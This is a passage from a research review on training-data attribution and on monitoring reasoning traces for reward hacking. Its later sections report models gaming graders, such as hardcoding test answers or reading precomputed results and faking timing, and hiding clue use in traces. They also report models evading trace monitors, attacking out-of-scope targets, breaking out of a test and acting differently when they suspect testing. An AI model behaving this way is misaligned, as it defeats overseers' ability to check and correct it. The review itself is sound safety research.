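Each test item pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, as in the study by Dai and colleagues. The researchers subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one.

They compared three approximations of the influence formula. GradSim ignores curvature and measures only how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients vary together across the training sentences and test items. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final correction.

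The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information from the model. The table shows results for the largest model trained on mixed public text and for a model trained on Wikipedia.

| What the item tests | Correct and incorrect versions | Top ten from the removed set, best influence method | Keyword search |
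|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
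| Facts, Wikipedia | Same kind of item | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was generally the weakest. Reflexives were easy for keyword search because "himself" is the word that distinguishes the two versions. The test on facts was unfair to keyword search because the subtraction cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". When the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version, keyword search did much better on facts.

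The facts were hard to isolate. The model trained on Wikipedia was right 20.5% of the time on facts supported by at least ten Wikipedia sentences, and removing those sentences from the training data lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. Some answers improved. For example, a model trained without "Warsaw" in its data could stop confusing Warsaw with Prague and name the Czech capital correctly.

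On the Wikipedia facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. K-FAC also tended to rank very short fragments highly, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to how they scaled the scores.

A top-ranked sentence from outside the removed set may still have influenced the model, because a model could learn part of a grammatical rule from related sentences. Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were of that kind. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so they can't say which ones mattered.

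### Removing the top-ranked examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *DATE-LM*, a set of benchmarks for data attribution, that finding relevant text can differ greatly from finding the text that influences a model. They fine-tuned models on facts, with ten supporting passages for each fact, and measured the share of those passages that each method placed in its top 50. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, keyword search found 87%, while LESS, a gradient-based method designed for fine-tuning, found 4%.

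Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the models. The Llama model still gave the facts 39% of the time after the keyword removals and 29% after the LESS removals. The LESS removals also lowered this rate more in the two smaller models. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can find examples that affect behaviour even when they rank the supporting passages poorly.

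The published results lack a control that this conclusion needs, which is retraining after removing ten random examples. The researchers tested facts that the original model had given consistently, so some would probably have disappeared after any retraining. If a method finds 4% of the supporting passages, but removing the examples it selects still eliminates most of the facts, it might be detecting indirect support, or some of those facts might have disappeared anyway.

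A second experiment made shared words less useful. The researchers altered half the training examples for each of 20 entities, for instance by replacing Microsoft with Google, and collected test questions that the model consistently answered falsely. They then removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the model.

| Method used to choose the removals | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
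|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similar internal activity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Similar gradients | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | Not run |

The figures show how often the false answers survived, so lower is better. Every gradient-based method in the table beat keyword search in each model it was tried on. These methods were therefore better than keyword search at predicting which examples mattered, although there is again no random control. The curvature correction, which takes most of the effort in EK-FAC, gave no advantage over selecting examples with similar gradients.

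Jiao and colleagues also mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked as most harmful and retrained. In all nine combinations of model and test, removing LESS's choices left the lowest rate of unsafe answers. A purpose-built safety classifier was better at identifying the unsafe examples, so here too better identification did not lead to a larger reduction in unsafe answers. But the results average over repeated answers, not repeated training runs, and some of the gaps are small.

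The attribution methods performed worse when the ordinary data included refusals of harmful requests. Such refusals look like unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. LESS's average precision for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while the best classifier's barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

Choosing data to improve a model was harder still. Jiao and colleagues used gradient similarity and LESS to select fine-tuning examples for three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Models trained on either method's selections scored below the average for three random selections on all three tests, even though both methods used 11 times as much compute. Most of the differences were small, but they contradicted the prediction that the selected examples would help more than random ones.

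### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) reports a broader failure. They tried to remove behaviours that OLMo, an open language model, had learned in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many attribution methods, but for most of these behaviours, filtering out the relevant examples and retraining had very little effect.

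A reader who attempted a quick replication partly disagreed, reporting in the discussion of Rosser and Lee's post that removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help. The reader also found much more bold text in the starting model than Rosser and Lee had, perhaps because the questions differed. Removing fine-tuning examples may not change a habit the model already has from pretraining, so Rosser and Lee repeated some key experiments from a version that had only been pretrained.

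Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether deletion is the wrong way to use them. They studied how four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the top and bottom 2.5%.

One example near the top was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal. If the scores are right, giving such "helpful" examples more weight should make a model refuse more often, and deleting them should make it refuse less often. The opposite should hold for the "harmful" examples at the bottom.

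Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of the selected examples, deleted them, or kept the questions and rewrote the replies. They made the same changes to random examples for comparison and fixed the order of the training data, so that reshuffling couldn't explain any differences.

Doubling or deleting the selected examples had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the replies had large effects, which were larger for the selected examples than for random ones. The model declined to answer more often when the new replies declined, and less often when they answered confidently.

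The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The table shows average scores across five tests of such requests, where higher is safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 80.5.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" end of the ranking | "Harmful" end of the ranking | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
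| Delete | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Doubling the "helpful" examples should have raised the score but lowered it on all five tests. Deleting them should have done more harm than deleting random examples but did less. Counting each test separately, the two ways of changing the weights allowed 20 checks of the predicted direction, and the scores moved as predicted in only 8.

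Luo and colleagues' result supports the claim that influence functions find good training examples to rewrite. For teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions, influence functions worked better than the other selection methods the researchers tried, including one based on the model's internal representation of whether a question is unanswerable. The result doesn't show that influence scores are accurate, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a new reply changes what the example teaches, and the scores were never meant to estimate that change. In the safety experiment, the model's refusals became stronger, but it also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

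### Why the estimate and retraining disagree

Researchers add curvature to the influence formula so that it works on models whose training stopped early. The score then no longer estimates the effect of retraining, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

Retraining is also a noisy standard, because two runs on the same data can give different models if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Suppose that removing a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01, while a new random start typically shifts it by 0.1 in either direction. Researchers would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the effect to reach twice its standard error. Some researchers therefore treat an attribution score as a distribution instead of a single number, an approach that *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*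 (2026) describes.

Adding up the influence scores of individual examples can also miss the effect of removing them together. If two web pages state the same obscure fact, removing either one may change almost nothing because the other remains, but if both are removed, the model may not learn the fact. Similarly, a habit that thousands of fine-tuning examples encourage could survive the removal of several hundred because the rest still encourage it, which may explain some of Rosser and Lee's results.

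An influence score can be calculated exactly and still disagree with the result of retraining if the two measure different effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to measure, how to change the example, and how the model then adjusts. They tested this on a simple image classifier with a single best set of weights, where they could compute most of the effects without the usual approximations.

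Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings, even when both effects were calculated exactly. The rankings from the influence formula and a single training step were almost unrelated. When Li and colleagues kept the three choices fixed, the remaining error grew with the size of the change. They conclude that researchers should compare an estimate only with a test of the same question.

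Defenders of influence functions therefore have a reasonable reply to the failed deletions. The score estimates the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, whereas deleting 2.5% of the data is a large change to many examples at once. Grosse and colleagues had made a similar point about word order.

If the reply is right, the mathematics holds but the method is less useful in practice. Developers usually want to know what will happen if they remove a whole set of documents, and they can't do much with a tiny change to one example. An accurate local score is only a hypothesis about the effect of removing the set, and retraining experiments give mixed evidence on whether such hypotheses are correct.

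### Measuring influence on a concept

The choice of behaviour is the easiest of the three to change. An ordinary influence score covers every word of a single answer, including the incidental ones. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model advises a user on violent revenge and mentions identity checks and speech laws in passing. The ordinary scores pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

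Kowal and colleagues keep the rest of the formula but instead measure the effect on a direction inside the model that becomes active when the model shows a trait, such as being "evil". They tested both versions on fine-tuning data that was half ordinary and half bad, including dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to sums. Fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples like these can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

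The researchers ranked the training examples, then retrained the models either without the top-ranked examples or on those alone. Removing the top examples consistently reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Concept influence outperformed ordinary influence functions across the datasets, and retraining confirmed the direction of its predictions for the two models tested, which have 7 and 8 billion weights.

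Cheaper methods explain part of this success. Kowal and colleagues show that if they ignore curvature and simplify how changes to the weights affect internal activity, the calculation reduces to

score = v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)]

Here v is the concept direction, a is the internal activity on a reply, and the dot product measures how far the difference in activity points along v. Leaving out the model's own reply gives a simpler filter, v · a(training reply). This filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while concept influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the curvature.

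The simple filter did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as with harmful opinions. It sometimes failed completely on wrong solutions to sums, which don't look "evil" on the surface, while the full influence calculation still worked. This is the clearest case for using the full calculation.

On real conversations, the simple, low-compute filter worked better than every other method in the comparison, including both versions of the influence function. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on a public collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

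## Reward hacking caught in reasoning traces

Kowal and colleagues tested filters that look for bad examples in the training data. Developers can also look for bad habits in a model's reasoning traces. OpenAI already uses monitors that read these traces to catch reward hacking, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and gives it three tests. A real solution would exclude weekends from the count. A simple reward hack would instead check for the dates used in the tests and return the expected answers, with lines such as `if start == "2026-03-02": return 5`. This code would pass all three tests but wouldn't work for any other dates.

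### How a monitor scores a run

A monitor reads the task and a record of the run, then scores how likely it is that the model cheated. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every run that scores above it.

A monitor's recall is the share of runs containing a hack that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, and the monitor flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 honest runs. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

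Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the share of honest runs flagged, so recall means little by itself. OpenAI therefore uses a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies recall by the share of honest runs left unflagged. The monitor in the example scores 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero.

To calculate either rate, researchers also need to know which runs really contained a hack. That is often the hardest part.

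### Hacks that the models spelled out

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many hacks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found by OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its program searched for the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

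METR then tested whether the hacks appeared in o3's reasoning traces. It built a monitor that read the instructions, the trace and the final output, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR read the flagged traces and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking, written in terse and often ungrammatical English.

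This confirms that traces can reveal hacks, but ten random cases are far too few to estimate how many hacks the monitor missed among the other 2,737. A monitor that read only o3's visible output might have caught the same hacks, since the reasoning in the traces closely resembled what o3 wrote there.

In an earlier comparison, METR looked for reward hacks in runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by checking unusually high scores and by having a model review the outputs. Both methods found the same two hacks, the reviewing model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. The reviewing model caught four of the five known hacks, but nobody knows how many both methods missed.

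Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had published similar traces in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, quotes several of them, including one in which a model in training wrote "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Training a model against a monitor can make that monitor less reliable, so a drop in flags after such training isn't good evidence that the hacking has stopped.

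Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the trace. A monitor that recognised only explicit rationales would catch at most 72% of those episodes, though the other 28% might contain other clues.

### Shortcuts that the trace leaves out

In the working-days example, the model might write a sensible analysis of weekends and then submit the list of memorised answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies training models to write more faithful traces, calls this silent reward hacking. Its test for coding tasks counts how often a model submits such a lookup table, and how many of those submissions have traces that also contain lookup code.

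Anthropic looked for omissions of this kind by re-asking multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got wrong, this time with a clue to the right answer. One clue was grading code that accepted only A, and another was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A. If the model now answered A, the researchers assumed that it had used the clue and checked whether it mentioned the clue. According to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Anthropic reported that the model acknowledged the clue 60% of the time for clues that imitated flattery of an expert and 0% of the time for clues that imitated reward hacking.

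These results look bad for monitoring, and they fit the circuit evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku could work backwards from a hint without its written reasoning showing this. But a model can also get a multiple-choice question right by luck on the second attempt, and then it has no use of a hint to mention. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those (31%) right the second time. Anthropic's follow-up research corrected for blind guessing, though METR points out that a model may rule out one or two options first and so guess better than chance.

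Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging a trace unfaithful because it leaves out a hint. They argue that written reasoning compresses a much larger computation, so such a trace may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed this hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

If the only sign of cheating is the use of a clue, and the trace doesn't mention the clue, it makes no difference to a monitor whether the trace is false or merely incomplete. Guan and colleagues therefore ask whether a monitor can work out what the model did. They give the example of a model doing long multiplication that never writes down that 2 × 2 is 4. Anyone who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can still follow the trace.

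### METR's reply: clues that need working out

METR argued that Anthropic's clues were too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning about it. If a clue takes some reasoning to understand, that reasoning should appear in the trace.

To test this, METR changed Anthropic's design in three ways:

1. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those a model had failed in all ten attempts. A lucky guess was then very unlikely.
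2. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue with no written reasoning, and classified a clue as requiring a trace if the model managed this 1% of the time or less.
3. It told the models firmly to use the clues, because they otherwise tended to ignore them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

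METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, an open model. It judged the traces by two standards. The strict one required the model to mention the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted traces that showed the main steps of decoding it. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace in which the model multiplies 8 by 2 and then adds 7 passes the relaxed standard even if the model never mentions a clue.

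The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with difficult clues, but hardly ever failed by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, METR found only three where the model might have left out both the steps and any mention of the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

METR also built a detector, which is closer to what a developer would use. The detector used o3 to read the problem, the trace and the answer, without the clue, and judge whether the model had really solved the problem. On prompts held back for the test, it had 99.3% recall and a 3.8% false-positive rate. Recall was still about 99% for clues that a model could decode at a glance. So the detector usually identified clue use even when the trace didn't disclose it.

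The detector's task may have been easier than real monitoring. The runs with clues used problems too hard for the model, while the runs without clues used problems it could sometimes solve. The detector could therefore have detected the lack of a convincing solution, or other differences between the prompts, rather than the clue. METR acknowledges that the two sets of runs came from different kinds of prompt, and that a model told to use a clue is an imperfect proxy for one that cheats unprompted.

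A false-positive rate of 3.8% would also be a problem in practice. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its task sets. If the detector performed equally well there, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct flags and 377 false ones.

The general pattern has held up in other models. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. They often followed simple hints without saying so, but when the hints needed computation, they did this at close to the rate expected without a hint. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that models often reveal their intent when a reward hack takes several steps and some exploration, but often don't mention it when the hack is direct.

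The disagreement between Anthropic and METR is therefore mostly about which kind of task resembles dangerous misconduct. METR expects that a model will usually need written reasoning to plan sabotage or write code that fools a grader. But a model can also reward hack by copying an answer already visible to it, which doesn't require written reasoning.

### Reading reasoning and reading actions in 2026

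METR's argument depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks with its written reasoning switched off than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task models can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Models may therefore be able to use some clues without a trace that they needed one for in 2025.

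The card compares three kinds of monitor: one that reads only the trace, one that reads only the actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. GPT-5.6 Sol acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI checks its answers against labels from a separate grader. Across the whole set of tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs.

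But Astra's traces were less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra at most trace lengths, and monitors that read everything generally did worse too. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which were sometimes empty or nearly empty and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed for longer traces.

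The Impossible Coding Tasks are the tests most relevant to reward hacking. On these, Astra's traces were harder to monitor than Sol's, even when the researchers compared short traces of equal length. This was partly because Astra tended to describe workarounds as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol described them more plainly as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

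The comparison slightly favoured Astra on longer traces, but OpenAI doesn't count that as a real improvement. Sol's honest runs set off more false alarms because its traces included hacks that it tried and then reversed, which a monitor that reads reasoning can mistake for misconduct.

In another set of tests, OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage and hide it. Monitors that could see the actions did much better than those that saw only the trace. The two results are compatible, because destructive actions are often incriminating in themselves, while it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model did badly on purpose. Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection when told to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required, which is what METR's argument would predict.

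OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the style of their traces, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't control its traces probably can't disguise them either. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

Such comparisons can mislead if the sample is small. To find out whether a hint affected a model, researchers compare its answers with and without the hint, and random variation can make a hint that had no effect seem to have had one. They then count the monitor as having missed an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this error had caused an apparent fall in monitoring performance during one training run. They now use part of the sample to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra,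 so this error is unlikely to explain the decline.

The decline seems to have continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. According to thezvi, monitors that see both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

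### Detection, early warning and forecasts

Researchers may be able to use a reasoning trace to detect a hack in the run that produced it, predict the hack before it happens, or predict that the model will cheat on other tasks. A study can confirm that traces work for detection without testing either kind of prediction.

| Study | Reveals a hack or shortcut in the same run | Warns before the act | Foretells cheating on other tasks |
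|---|---|---|---|
| METR on o3's traces | Yes, in a small sample | Recorded early plans, but not how often they led to hacks | Untested |
| Anthropic's simple clues | Often not mentioned | Untested | Untested |
| METR's harder clues | Yes, with 99.3% recall | Untested | Untested |
| OpenAI's comparison of monitors | Yes, but less well for Astra than for Sol | Untested | Untested |
| OpenAI's simulated deployment | Assumed, since monitors supplied the labels | Untested | Forecast made from behaviour |

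The monitors in these studies read traces of finished runs. To measure how well monitors predict hacks, researchers would have to cut off each trace just before the hack, have the monitor predict whether one will follow, and repeat the test on truncated traces from honest runs.

METR came closest to this when it ran o3 20 times with each of several versions of a prompt and counted how often the model described a plan to hack in its first output. It did so in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 95% when told to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended, 80% when told not to cheat, and 70% when told not to reward hack. These plans appeared early enough for someone to step in. But METR used the plan as its measure of hacking and didn't report how often a plan led to a hack, or how often o3 hacked without first describing a plan. Anyone who simply expected o3 to cheat on this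 task would also have been right most of the time.

Traces from Astra show why a monitor can't treat every worrying thought as a warning. In just under 4% of runs on one set of hard security problems, Astra considered whether there might be other AI agents it could contact. It arguably tried to contact one in only 0.2% of runs, so about 19 in 20 alarms based on the thought alone would have been false.

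Reasoning that looks reassuring can be just as misleading. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges with internet access, apparently by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt the model, every trace showed Astra considering which targets were in scope, yet it often went on to attack targets that weren't.

According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 alerted the company. Later that month, models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said missing traces would have greatly hindered it. The traces helped people reconstruct what had happened, but it's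 unclear from this incident whether a monitor would have raised the alarm in time, because OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool-using runs of its newest model only afterwards.

### What foretells cheating on other tasks

Forecasting whether a model will cheat on other tasks is an input prediction, and the obvious baseline is how often it has cheated before. METR's results show that this baseline can be poor. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 hacked more than 43 times as often as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see RE-Bench's whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. Thaman likewise found that models that don't hack on standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

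Models' self-reports aren't much help either. METR notes that models will claim they would never do anything like reward hacking and then do it.

The best-known evidence that reward hacking leads to other misconduct comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased misconduct such as deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested the model only in chats would have wrongly predicted good behaviour on those tasks.

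In that study, the predictor was the hacking the model had learned in training. A developer who noticed the hacking from failed tests or odd scores could have made the same forecast without reading a trace. Monitoring traces could reveal hacks that other checks miss, but the forecast would still be based on the hacking itself. To show that traces improve the forecast, researchers would have to find that two models that hack equally often but reason differently about it later behave differently on other tasks.

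OpenAI made a more direct forecast before releasing Astra. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace, and used a monitor to label the results. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times, so OpenAI expected about half as much serious misconduct from Astra.

Here too, the forecast came from behaviour, and the traces helped to label it. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable, because a model whose traces reveal less may be flagged less often for the same conduct. The problem is probably small for serious cases such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can see in the actions, but it could be larger for milder ones such as hidden uncertainty. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one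 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the forecast compares two sets of simulated runs, and confirming it would require the rates of misconduct in real use.

Other results for Astra depended heavily on the test. OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in very hard security problems, and Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating on other tasks, so this is some evidence that the training generalised. But a forecast of no cheating based on this test would have been wrong in the AI Security Institute's simulated challenges. There, Astra took malicious actions outside its remit in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

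Traces helped with interpreting these tests because they sometimes showed that Astra suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low misconduct rates it observed weren't substantial evidence about Astra's general behaviour. In the simulated deployment, OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced this suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

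This use of traces assumes that Astra behaves differently when it writes that it is in a test, which nobody has confirmed. The AI Security Institute says it is unclear how far Astra's suspicions affected its actions, and is running further experiments to find out. It also notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their remit.

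## Whether stated reasoning predicts answers to other questions

The studies of reward hacking left open whether reading a model's reasoning improves forecasts about other tasks. Researchers have tested this directly for ordinary questions, using input predictions, in which a person sees a model's answer and explanation for one question and guesses its answer to a changed version. They then check whether the explanation helped the person guess correctly.

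Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanations in ordinary prose predict its answers to other questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explain that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

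Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's answers to altered questions. It is unrelated to counterfactual simulation, the method described earlier that copies internal activity from one prompt into another.

### Why the score needs a baseline

The full test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees the question, the answer and an altered question, and guesses the model's new answer.
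3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
4. The researchers put the altered question to the model and score both guesses.

The explanation's contribution is the accuracy in step 3 minus the accuracy in step 2. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 altered questions.

| Model | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Contribution | Share of errors removed |
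|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 82 | +10 | 36% |
| B | 81 | 82 | +1 | 5% |
| C | 86 | 82 | −4 | −29% |

The three models' explanations look equally good on the second score alone, although model C's made the predictions worse. The last column divides the contribution by the number of errors in step 2 (10/28 for model A), because a predictor who is already accurate has less room to improve.

Chen and colleagues found that, for yes/no questions, predictions based on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time. They didn't report a score for predictions made without the explanations, so we can't tell how many of those answers people would have guessed anyway. Very bad explanations did lower the score, which fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

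"Do Models Explain Themselves?" also found that people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility didn't correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. That sounds sensible, but GPT-4 then denied that it was hard to find pork belly there.

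The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning traces predict a model's answers to other questions better than explanations requested after the answer. Traces might predict better because they come before the answer and can affect it, whereas a model asked to explain itself afterwards may be making up a justification.

### Volunteers gained more confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) ran the full test with 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no general-knowledge questions. GPT-4's explanations were either step-by-step reasoning given before the answer or justifications given after it.

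The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The volunteers read the explanations on a second pass through the questions, so extra thinking time could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped them when it gave a rule that applied directly to the altered question, but that a persuasive detail could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. From this, a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a right guess to a wrong one.

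Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, and these seemed to benefit far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gained about 30 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 gained about 15. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made almost no difference.

However, the model predictors could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 57% of questions when it did not see the explanation and 91% when it did. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Replacing each refusal with a coin toss reduces the gain in overall accuracy from 33 points to 16. The volunteers had to guess every time, which probably explains part of the gap between them and the models.

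### Written reasoning compared with feature attributions

In June, the same researchers compared written reasoning with feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature affected the answer. A feature here is a piece of the input text, not something inside the model. The method alters these pieces and measures how the output changes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights about encyclopedia passages. The altered question was another question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini, given the passage, had to predict the model's exact answer in each of 1,204 cases. For each kind of explanation, the table shows the smallest and largest gains in GPT-5 mini's accuracy across the three models.

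| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| An attribution that another model had put into fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential single word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer was by far the most useful here, and fluent wording didn't help. But much of the gain seems to come from information about the passage rather than about the model. The Llama model's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting the Llama model, and by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, when it was predicting the other two models.

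The two questions could also be very similar. In one published example, the altered question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a date, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

### The case for self-explanations

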